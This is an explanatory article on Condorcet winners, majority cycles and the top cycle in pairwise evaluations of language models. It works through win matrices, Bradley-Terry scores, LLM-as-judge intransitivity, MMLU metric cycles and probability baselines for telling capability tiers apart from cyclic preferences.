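# Condorcet winners and cycles in comparisons of language models: telling tiers of ability from cyclic preferences

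## What are a Condorcet winner and a cycle among language models?

People often rank language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt) by comparing them in pairs. Two models answer the same prompt, and a user, a scoring metric, a game or another language model acting as judge decides which did better. Voting theorists have studied such contests since the eighteenth century, and they call whatever decides a comparison a voter. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) extends the term to AI by treating each task on which several systems compete as one voter, with its own preference among them.

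If one model beats every other model in the comparisons, it is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who analysed majority votes in a 1785 essay. Three models form a cycle if the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. No ranking of those three models agrees with all three results.

When one strong model stands above several close ones, a leaderboard can give people choosing a model a useful order, even if the order of the close ones is unclear. But models whose majority preferences form a cycle have no order. The two cases are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest, because one field can contain both.

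### Reading a win matrix

A win matrix is a table that gives, for every pair of models, the share of comparisons each one won. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang and colleagues, describes a platform where people vote between two models' answers, and lists estimating this matrix as a goal. Here is an invented matrix for four models, with 100 comparisons for each pair. Each cell gives the share that the model on the left won against the model at the top.

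| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 62% | 58% | 66% |
| B | 38% | – | 55% | 46% |
| C | 42% | 45% | – | 57% |
| D | 34% | 54% | 43% | – |

Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 100%, so six numbers determine the whole table. A model beats another when its row has a value above 50% in the other's column. All three cells in A's row are above 50%, so A beats B, C and D. Among the others, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B.

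A Condorcet winner is a model that wins more than half of its comparisons against each of the other models. The definition ignores the size of the margins. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates, and the Condorcet winner beats its rivals 13–8, 11–10 and 14–7. The candidate that lost by a single vote beats one of the others 21–0, and the method of Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, which counts margins, would have elected that candidate instead. So a Condorcet winner need not be far ahead of any other model, and a claim that one model is much stronger than the rest must be based on the win percentages.

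In a cycle, or non-transitive triple, one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, each by majority. B, C and D form a cycle in the table. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that show a cycle among three programs that play the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another version 70% of the time, the second version won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time.

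The top cycle is the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside the group. When a Condorcet winner exists, the top cycle is that model alone, here A. Now suppose that D had won 66% of its comparisons with A. Any model that beats a member of the group must also be in the group. Since D would beat A, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, including any one of them would bring in the other three, so this one changed result would expand the top cycle from A to all four models.

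*Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check by hand. The top cycle is the set of models that can reach every other model along a path of wins. In the altered table, B loses to A and D but still qualifies because it beats C, which beats D, which beats A. Theorists have invented the idea several times, and *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) lists its names, including the Good set (1971) and the Smith set (1973).

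There is always exactly one top cycle. Berchenko and Liu (2026) add, in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, that without ties it has either one member or at least three. It cannot have two, because one would beat the other as well as every model outside the set, and so would form the top cycle by itself. When there are three or more members, they can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next.

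### What a winner implies about cycles

A Condorcet winner cannot be part of a cycle, because every model in a cycle loses to another model and a Condorcet winner loses to none. This holds for cycles of any length.

If a field has no Condorcet winner and no ties, it contains a cycle of three models. Without a Condorcet winner, every model loses to at least one other. Starting at any model, we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that one, and so on. Because the field is finite, this path eventually returns to a model already on it, forming a loop in which each model loses to the next. If the loop has more than three members, it contains three neighbours X, Y and Z, where X beats Y and Y beats Z. If Z beats X, these three form a cycle. If X beats Z, removing Y leaves a loop with one fewer member. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

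Ties can leave a set of models with neither a Condorcet winner nor a cycle. This happens if A and B split their comparisons evenly and both beat C. Lanctot and colleagues would call A and B weak Condorcet winners, meaning that each wins or ties all its contests.

A Condorcet winner can exist even when the models it beats form a cycle. The table shows one example, and adding a model that beats all three members of any three-model cycle produces another. The added model's wins don't change the results among the other three.

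A set of language models can have both a Condorcet winner and cycles, so evidence for one is not in itself evidence against the other. Finding a Condorcet winner establishes which model is on top but not how the rest are ordered, and there may be cycles among them. A cycle is evidence against a best model only if it includes the models at the top.

In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four language models on a Japanese finance benchmark. They found a Condorcet winner and no cycle, and interpreted this pattern as "capability tiering". A tier is a group of models that differ much less from each other than from the models above and below them. Four models form four triples, and the three that include the Condorcet winner cannot be cycles. Once the winner is known, the absence of cycles therefore depends only on the fourth triple.

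The size of the top cycle also describes only the top of the ranking. It is one whenever there is a Condorcet winner, even if the next thirty models all form cycles with one another. Berchenko and Liu treat the size as a measure of consensus, where a small set marks out a clear top tier and a large one indicates widespread majority cycles. This is reasonable for the top of the ranking. Cycles lower down can be found by removing the top cycle, finding the top cycle of the remaining models, and repeating until no models remain. In the table, this gives A alone and then B, C and D together. If there are no cycles or ties, each step removes one model.

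Even the full sorting treats every observed majority as a real preference. The three results in the table's cycle are 55%, 57% and 54%. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of each share is about five points, so three exactly equal models could easily produce these numbers. A's 62% and 66% are harder to attribute to chance. The table therefore can't distinguish a strong model above a tier of three near-equals from a strong model above a true cycle.

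### One score per model

Leaderboards usually publish a score for each model and leave the win matrix in the background. The standard way to get such scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each competitor one number for strength and derives every win probability from the difference of two numbers. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

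P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probability is 50% when the strengths are equal and rises towards 100% as a increases above b. The Elo rating used in chess has the same form on a different scale.

The formula is simpler in log-odds. The odds of a win with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds that A beats B are just a − b. Going around any triple, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, gives

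(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

Every strength appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero whatever the strengths are.

Balduzzi and colleagues show that one score per player can generate a table of win probabilities if and only if the log-odds around every triple sum to zero. When the sums are zero, each model's score can be its log-odds against any one reference model, because the difference between two scores then equals the log-odds between those two models. This test requires a result for every pair. For tables with missing pairs, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the condition for every closed loop of compared pairs, including loops longer than three.

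Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, and adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. That is a win rate of about 69%. If the observed rate is 55%, A still beats C, and all three majorities agree with the order A, B, C. But the log-odds around the triple now sum to 0.61, and no three strengths can reproduce the three win rates. This is soft intransitivity. If the observed rate is 45%, the sum is 1.01 and C beats A, which makes a cycle. (A rate of 80% would also break the rule, in the other direction.)

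Every cycle violates the zero-sum condition, because the three log-odds are all positive when taken in the direction of the wins. But many tables violate the condition without containing a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that this is common in real games, many of which they call "transitive, not additive". A table with a cycle can also violate the condition by less than a table without one. If three models beat each other in a circle with 51% each, their log-odds sum to only 0.12, about a fifth of the sum in the 55% example, which has no cycle. Whether a cycle appears depends on which side of 50% each result falls, so a slight departure from a single scale is enough to produce one if the models are close.

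Soft intransitivity can change which model ranks first. In an example of Xing's, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C about 88% of the time (converted from his log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0). A is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, when every pair counts equally, the win probabilities implied by the fitted scores add up to each player's actual total over all opponents. B's total is 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 and A's is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so B gets the higher score.

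A different loss of information matters more for telling tiers from cycles. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts a 50% result for every contest, as both Balduzzi and colleagues and Lanctot and colleagues point out. Three identical players would receive the same ratings. Much the same happens with a Bradley-Terry fit to the invented matrix, which puts A clearly on top, gives B, C and D nearly equal scores, and predicts that every contest among those three will be within four points of even. On a leaderboard, this looks exactly like one strong model above a tier of three, because the cycle is visible only in the win matrix.

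### One prompt or the average of many

A cycle can occur on a single prompt or across a whole benchmark, and either can occur without the other. On a single prompt, one judge, acting as a single voter, may prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. In an averaged win matrix, each cell combines the verdicts on many prompts, and a cycle means that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in these combined results.

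Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles both on single instructions and in the average over many. They had the language model GPT-4-Turbo compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. The judge's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of the instructions for three models far apart in quality, and on 8.5% for three models of similar quality. They then averaged the judge's preferences over all the instructions to build a win matrix for 20 models. None of the 1,140 possible triples of models formed a cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that the transitive verdicts outnumbered the others and so dominated the average.

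Soft intransitivity remained after the averaging. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, split its comparisons with GPT-4o evenly, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If the models' strengths lay on a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 0.72. This small gap does not change which model wins the majority of comparisons in any pair.

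So cycles on individual prompts need not produce a cycle in the average. The average can also contain a cycle when every individual ranking is consistent, which is what people usually mean by Condorcet's paradox. If one voter ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

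## How can a majority go in a circle when no single voter does?

The three voters in this paradox can just as well be three types of prompt. Suppose that a benchmark has coding, writing and maths prompts, and that three models always finish in the same order on prompts of the same type:

| Prompt type | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Maths | C | A | B |

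If each type makes up a third of the benchmark, the three models form the same cycle as before, with each beating the next on 67% of the benchmark.

The circle is possible because "the majority" is a different group each time. Coding prompts are in the majority that ranks A above B and in the majority that ranks B above C, but the other two types of prompt outvote them by ranking C above A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that although each voter has a best option, the majority has none, because most voters prefer some other option to whichever one we pick.

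The cycle depends on the mix of prompts. A loses to B only on writing prompts, B loses to C only on maths prompts, and C loses to A only on coding prompts, so there is a cycle exactly when each type makes up less than half of the benchmark. With 50% coding prompts and 25% of each other type, A beats B and B beats C on 75% of prompts, but A and C tie. With 60% coding prompts, A beats C too, and the majority order is A, B, C. A benchmark designer could therefore remove the cycle by adding coding prompts, without changing any model.

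Real prompts would also produce the other three possible rankings of A, B and C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for a cycle in any mix of the six rankings: the shares of prompts that rank A over B, B over C and C over A are all above one half or all below it. Suppose that 60% of the prompts divide evenly among the three rankings in the table and 40% divide evenly among the other three. Each model still beats the next in a circle, but on 53% of the prompts instead of 67%.

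The cycle is weaker still when results within each prompt type are partly random. If the results on each type follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the best model beats the second 70% of the time and the second beats the worst 70% of the time, then the best beats the worst 84% of the time. With equal shares of the three types, A's win rate against B is the average of 70% on coding, 16% on writing and 70% on maths, which is 52%. B has the same win rate against C, and C has the same win rate against A. Mixing prompt types that each fit a single scale of strength can therefore produce a cycle, but a very faint one. It would take about 3,000 comparisons per pair for this lead to reach two standard errors. With fewer comparisons, the three models look like a tier of equals, even though every prompt type separates them clearly.

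### Five sources of a cycle

In these examples, each voter is consistent, but the voters disagree with each other. Only a cycle that arises this way is a social-choice effect in the strict sense. A win matrix alone can't show that disagreement caused a three-way cycle, because four other things can produce the same matrix.

A single judge's preferences can form a circle before any votes are added up. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, describes two situations in which this tends to happen. In the first, the answers differ by less than the judge can notice, so each neighbouring pair seems almost equally good and the choices can run in a circle. In the second, the criteria conflict. For example, one answer is the most rigorous, moderately vivid and the least rich, while each of its rivals has an advantage of its own. A judge that preferred whichever answer won on more criteria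 would then produce the same kind of circle as the prompt table, with criteria in place of prompt types.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's choices may look incoherent because they come from several orderings, each coherent in itself. If a different ordering shapes each reply, the model's verdicts on A and B, B and C, and C and A can form a cycle that none of the orderings contains. On this account, whether we call the cycle self-contradiction or disagreement among voters depends partly on whether we count the model as one voter or several.

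In games, a cycle can arise because a model's way of playing works better against some opponents than others, as in rock, paper, scissors. Everyone may agree on who won each game, in which case a different mix of voters would not remove the cycle.

A cycle can also appear because different voters decided different pairs. In the benchmark with 60% coding prompts, the majority order is A, B, C. Suppose that the people who compare A with C are mostly writers, who bring 60% writing prompts and 20% of each other type. C then wins 80% of those comparisons, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Either group would have produced a consistent order if it had compared all three pairs, so the cycle comes entirely from combining the two groups' results in one table.

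Even the same voters may judge different pairs on different grounds. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. In 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, it found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. More decisive votes move a win rate further from 50% without changing which model wins, so by itself this effect produces soft intransitivity but no cycle.

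Sampling noise can produce a circle even when voters have no preferences. If a fair coin toss decides each pair among three models, the results form a circle one time in four. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Xing simulated Chatbot Arena votes from a Bradley-Terry model, which allows no cycles, chance alone left an average of 2.5% of the variation in log-odds that no set of scores could explain.

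### Accuracy against speed and length

Metrics make unusually clean voters. Each one gives every model a number, so a metric that always votes for the better number cannot contradict itself, and the same metrics can decide every pair. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles among metrics in HELM, an evaluation framework that records accuracy, speed and other properties of language models. They used its results for 23 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the models gave these results:

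| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Run time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 byte) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

The pattern is the same as for the three prompt types. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and run time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on run time and length. The cycle is real, but it depends on giving the three metrics equal votes and ignoring margins. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and giving answers 0.17 bytes shorter, even though GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the length metric here measures little more than stray characters.

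To find out how widespread such cycles are, Gordienko and colleagues took six metrics: exact match with the correct answer, run time, length in bytes, length in tokens (the units in which a model produces text), and two measures of the probability the model assigns to text, log probability and perplexity. Six metrics form 20 triples, and each triple served in turn as a set of three voters. For each subject and each triple of metrics, the procedure was as follows:

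1. Keep the models that have a value for all three metrics, and reverse the sign where lower is better.
2. Compare every pair of models. A metric votes only if the two scores differ by more than a tolerance, which the paper describes only as small, and otherwise abstains.
3. Search for three models that beat each other in a circle.

The paper counts a subject as cyclic if at least one triple of metrics produces a cycle, and 51 of the 57 subjects qualify. For each of these, it also identifies the most robust cycle, meaning the one whose smallest supporting score gap is largest.

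A subject counted if it had even one cycle among three models under three metrics. Only 22 of the models had results for all the subjects, but 22 models form 1,540 triples. With 20 triples of metrics, that gives up to 30,800 chances of a cycle in each subject. Abstentions stop a trivial gap from deciding a pair, but they also let one metric decide it alone when the other two abstain. So the figure of 51 out of 57 means that nearly every subject has a cycle somewhere among these models and metrics. It doesn't give the chance that a particular comparison of a few models will contain one.

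A separate test by Gordienko and colleagues comes closer to that. They chose 83 sets of three to nine models and ranked each set in each subject by accuracy, run time and length, which made 4,731 contests. This time every metric voted on every pair, with ties broken alphabetically. The majority produced a consistent order in 3,825 contests (81%) and a cycle in the other 906. In 140 of those, one model still beat all the others. That number would probably be higher if every set had more than three models. In the 35 sets with only three, any cycle includes every model, so none can beat all the others.

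Winners above cycles were more common when more systems were compared. Seven classifiers (programs that sort data into categories, not language models) were compared on accuracy, training time and test time across 80 datasets from the OpenML suite. Forty datasets gave a consistent order, 21 had a Condorcet winner above a cycle, and 19 had no winner. Another comparison used six classifiers, a different set of three metrics, and 63 datasets from the PMLB suite. Twelve of those datasets had a cycle, and 9 of the 12 had a winner. A cycle in the results therefore often makes no difference to someone choosing a single system.

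Some of these patterns would change with a different sample of questions. For the 3,825 contests without a cycle, the MMLU questions were redrawn at random many times and all three metrics recalculated. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, the whole order stayed the same in 76%, and a cycle appeared in about 6%. The 906 contests with cycles were not tested this way, so it is unclear how many of those cycles come from lasting conflicts between the metrics and how many from small gaps that a different sample could reverse.

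### When cycles cannot arise

When every voter is consistent, a majority can cycle among three models only if each model is the best of the three for some voter, the middle one for another, and the worst for a third. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Any two majorities of the same voters have at least one voter in common, so at least one voter prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks them A, B, C. By the same argument, another voter ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give this proof in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, for a result that goes back to the economist Amartya Sen.

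Three models therefore cannot form a cycle, whatever the mix of prompts, if one of them is never the best of the three on any prompt, never the worst, or never in the middle. Sen called preferences value-restricted if every triple meets this condition. With an odd number of voters, such preferences always give a consistent majority order. The argument assumes that each voter ranks all the models without ties, which will not hold exactly for a benchmark with noisy results on each prompt.

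The best-known preferences that pass the check are single-peaked. This means that we can arrange the models along a line, say from smallest to largest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Of any three models, no voter then ranks the one between the other two last. With an odd number of voters, we can also find the winner by arranging the voters in the order of their favourites along the line. The middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Against any model to its left, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to their right, who together are more than half. The same argument applies to models on its right.

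Voters can all have different favourites without creating a cycle, as an example from the MMLU subject on human aging shows. A newer version of GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on run time, and an older version of GPT-4 on length. The older GPT-4 also ranks second on the other two metrics, so it fits between its rivals on a line and beats each of them by two metrics to one. In formal logic, no model could take the middle position, because each of the three ranked last on some metric.

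Arranging models on a line restricts voters' possible rankings much more than arranging them on a plane. Elkind and colleagues show that if voters' preferences only need to be single-peaked in a weaker, two-dimensional sense, every possible set of rankings of four models qualifies, including sets that produce a majority cycle. So knowing that models differ along a couple of dimensions, such as capability and style, is not enough to rule out cycles.

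We can also arrange the voters in a line instead of the models. Suppose we order prompts from easy to hard, and any two models change places in the ranking at most once along the line. Such preferences are called single-crossing, and with an odd number of prompts, the ranking on the middle prompt matches the majority preference for every pair of models. This would fit a benchmark where small models do best on easy prompts and large ones on hard prompts, but not one where a model falls behind another on medium prompts and recovers on hard ones.

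Gordienko and colleagues tested MMLU for single-peaked preferences and for two other conditions, group-separability and near-agreement. Preferences are group-separable if any set of models can be split into two groups such that every voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which. With three models, one group contains a single model, and no voter ranks that model in the middle. Near-agreement means that any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models. Only one pair is then in dispute, and its two models are neighbours in every ranking, so the majority can prefer either one without creating a cycle.

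For these tests they used a different set of six metrics, made up of four ways of scoring accuracy plus run time and length in bytes. Taken three at a time across the 83 sets of models and 57 subjects, they gave these results:

| Metrics used as voters | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for speed or length | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
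| One for accuracy, plus speed and length | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Cycles are rare in the middle row more likely because the two accuracy metrics usually agree than because accuracy and efficiency rarely conflict. The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the correct text, so they usually rank the models alike, and as two voters of three they outvote run time or length. When accuracy has only one vote, the conflict shows, and almost a fifth of the contests contain a cycle. Someone assembling a benchmark can thus make cycles nearly disappear by counting the same quality twice.

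The bottom row also shows that majorities are often consistent even when the conditions fail, since far more contests are free of cycles than are single-peaked or group-separable. The conditions depend only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold each. With 60% coding prompts, for example, all three rankings needed for a cycle are still present, but the majority order is the coding prompts' order.

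The same arithmetic guarantees a Condorcet winner whenever more than half of the voters rank one model first. Those voters alone give it a majority against every other model, however they rank the rest. A model can also win without such a majority, as the older GPT-4 did on human aging, where only one of three metrics ranked it first.

Even when voters agree on the best model, the others can form a cycle. But if every model in an upper tier beats every model in a lower one, any cycle must lie within a single tier, because a cycle that crossed tiers would need a lower-tier model to beat an upper-tier one.

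## When does finding no cycle tell us anything?

Models in the same tier are the most likely to form a cycle, because small errors can reverse the results between them. But near-equal models also often come out in a consistent order by chance. A table without cycles is therefore strong evidence of a real order only if such tables would rarely appear without one.

### How often chance gives a consistent order

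The simplest baseline treats every majority as a separate coin flip. Three models have three pairs and so eight possible patterns of wins. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, which means that three models form a cycle 25% of the time. In general, k models have k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each of the k! possible orders matches exactly one pattern of wins, so

P(no cycle) = k! / 2^(k(k − 1)/2).

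This is 24/64, or 37.5%, for four models and about 0.015% for eight. Twenty models have 1,140 triples, of which 285 would be cyclic on average, and the chance that none would be is less than 1 in 10^38. (Multiplying 75% by itself once per triple gives the wrong answer, because triples share pairs. For four models it gives 32%.)

Coin flips are a fair baseline when different voters decide each pair. When the same voters decide every pair, a better baseline is impartial culture, the assumption that each voter is equally likely to pick any full ranking. Three voters can then rank three models in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only when one voter holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or each of their reverses. Either set can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 cases, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle.

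Cycles become more common as the number of voters grows, but they never get near 25%. For very many voters, Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the chance of a Condorcet winner among three models as

3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 91.2%,

and their formula for four models gives 82.5%. The same figures appear in a table of results by William Gehrlein and others that Harrison-Trainor (2020) reproduces in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*.

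The 3/4 in the formula is the coin-flip result, and the rest comes from each voter being consistent. A appears first in two of the six rankings and last in another two, so a random voter ranks A either above both B and C or below both four times out of six. If A does well against B, it therefore tends to do well against C too. Harrison-Trainor proves more generally that, with many voters, the more circular a set of margins is, the less likely it is to occur.

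| Models | Winner, coin flips | No cycle, coin flips | Winner, impartial culture | No cycle, impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 82% | 74% |
| 5 | 31% | 12% | 75% | 51% |
| 6 | 19% | 2.2% | 68% | 31% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.015% | 58% | – |

The 51% and 31% come from simulations with 10,000 voters in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023). Both are slightly low because an even number of voters allows ties, and some ties prevent an order. The gap between the baselines widens quickly as models are added. Raffaelli and Marsili, in *A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus*, call the coin-flip formula a "naïve guess" that greatly underestimates how often consistent voters produce a consistent majority.

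Cycles can be more common than under either baseline. If every mix of the six rankings is equally likely, the cycle rate for three models and many voters is 6.25%. If each voter instead picks ABC, BCA or CAB with equal probability, a large group will almost always produce a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) corrects several earlier authors' suggestion that impartial culture is the worst case for finding a winner.

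Even under impartial culture, cycles are about as common as if coin flips decided each comparison when every pair is almost tied. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) examines this case. If all the margins are much smaller than their standard errors, every pattern of wins is about equally likely, and three models form a cycle about a quarter of the time.

At the other extreme, voters may share an order and depart from it only at random. In the Mallows model, each swap of neighbours that separates a ranking from a reference ranking makes it less likely by a constant factor. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, note that the probability that the language model at the top of the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, however weak the shared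 order is. With enough votes, even language models that differ too little for any user to notice will be ranked without a cycle.

### Four models, one of them a winner

Chang and colleagues compared four models on their finance benchmark and found a Condorcet winner and no cycle. Since the winner can't be part of a cycle, only the other three models could have formed one. If all the results are coin flips, the winner's results don't affect the others, and those three models are consistent 75% of the time. Under impartial culture with many voters, four models have a winner 82.45% of the time and a fully consistent order 73.95% of the time, so when there is a winner, the other three are consistent in about 90% of cases.

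A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the finding under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Let the first hypothesis be a clear order, with models so far apart that the results always follow it. The finding then has a probability of 1, and the ratios are:

| Finding | Clear order against coin flips | Clear order against impartial culture |
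|---|---|---|
| One model beats the other three | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| The other three form no cycle | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Both | 2.67 | 1.35 |

Most of the evidence for a clear order comes from there being a Condorcet winner. If someone knows there is a winner and still thinks a clear order and coin flips are equally likely, learning that the other three models form no cycle should raise their probability of a clear order from 50% to only 57%. If the alternative is impartial culture instead of coin flips, the probability rises to 53%.

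These ratios compare a clear order with no order at all. To tell tiers from cyclic preferences, we need to compare two other hypotheses, both of which put one strong model on top. In one, the remaining three are exactly equal and form a tier. In the other, they form a real cycle, in which each beats the next with the same underlying win rate. Suppose that each pair has 101 separate comparisons, so that no pair can tie. The tier gives no cycle 75% of the time, and the real cycle gives these results:

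| Underlying win rate in the cycle | Chance that the results show no cycle | Likelihood ratio, tier against cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 68% | 1.1 |
| 55% | 40% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 6% | 13 |

Finding no cycle is therefore good evidence against a strong cycle but almost no evidence against a weak one. The cycle that came from mixing coding, writing and maths prompts had win rates of 52%, so a study of this size would usually miss it.

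Finding no cycle is slight evidence for a strict order over a tier of equals. A strict order with wide gaps never produces a cycle, while three equal models produce one a quarter of the time, so finding none favours the strict order by 4 to 3. If the same consistent voters judge all three pairs, equal models produce a cycle only 9% of the time, so finding none hardly distinguishes the two.

### Larger fields

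With twenty models, finding no cycle would rule out both baselines, since even under impartial culture we would expect about 100 cyclic triples. The win matrix that Xu and colleagues built from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts has no cycle in 1,140 triples, so it rules out both. But this only excludes a field with no order anywhere. If twenty models fell into five widely separated tiers of four equal models each, only the 20 triples inside a tier could be cyclic. The chance of seeing no cycle would then be 0.7% if results within tiers were coin flips, and 22% if they followed impartial culture. Xu and colleagues used the same judge and instructions for every pair, which is closer to the second case.

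A triple with one very strong or very weak model has almost no chance of being cyclic, so the total number of triples in a study is a poor measure of how severely it tested for cycles. A better measure counts only the triples in which all three results are close.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the spacing matters, using a Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps between neighbouring strengths and one comparison per pair. Nearly all the cycles come from close neighbours, so the expected number of cycles grows only in proportion to the number of items. The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of items, so the cyclic fraction of triples shrinks towards zero.

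Liu and colleagues prove a result that seems to point the other way. Under impartial culture with at least three voters, the probability of at least one cycle among n alternatives is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of finding no cycle therefore falls at least exponentially as the number of alternatives grows. The same kind of bound holds for the Luce model, in which each alternative has a weight and a voter builds a ranking by repeated draws. The voter draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from those that remain, and so on. In this case the constants depend on the number of voters and on the limits within which the weights must lie.

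Those limits explain why the two results differ. Each new model extends the range of strengths when the gaps are equal, but when the weights are bounded, new models fall within a fixed range, so more and more of them are nearly equal.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models, which give each answer a single score, cannot fully capture human preferences. The Luce case supports this less well than the theorem may suggest. In the Luce model, the chance that a voter prefers one alternative to another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The voters' underlying preferences therefore fit a single scale exactly. Cycles appear because a fixed number of voters is too small to rank many alternatives reliably, and if the weights all differ, adding enough voters would remove them. A long leaderboard with few votes per pair is therefore likely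 to contain some cycles even if a single scale of strength is correct.

With three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows, while the chance of a consistent order, with no cycles, falls exponentially. As the table of baselines shows, six models under impartial culture have a winner 68% of the time but a consistent order only about a third of the time, so about half of the cases with a winner also have a cycle among the other models.

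Finding a cycle among very many triples, as in the search that found cycles in 51 of 57 MMLU subjects, is as unsurprising as finding none in a single triple.

### The coefficient of consistency

Instead of asking only whether a table has a cycle, we can count the cycles and compare the count with the largest possible number. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed this in 1940 as a measure of how reliable a judge is. The count does not require checking every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one model beats the other two. If model i beats sᵢ others, it is the top model in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting all of these from the total leaves the number of cyclic triples:

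T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The largest possible value of T is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

In the invented win matrix for models A, B, C and D, A beats the other three, and each of them beats one model. A is the top model in 3 × 2/2 = 3 of the four triples, and the remaining triple, B, C and D, is a cycle. The maximum for four models is 4 × 12/24 = 2 cycles, so ζ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Four models whose results are all coin flips also have an average ζ of 0.5, so the coefficient does not distinguish this field, which has a clear winner, from a typical random table.

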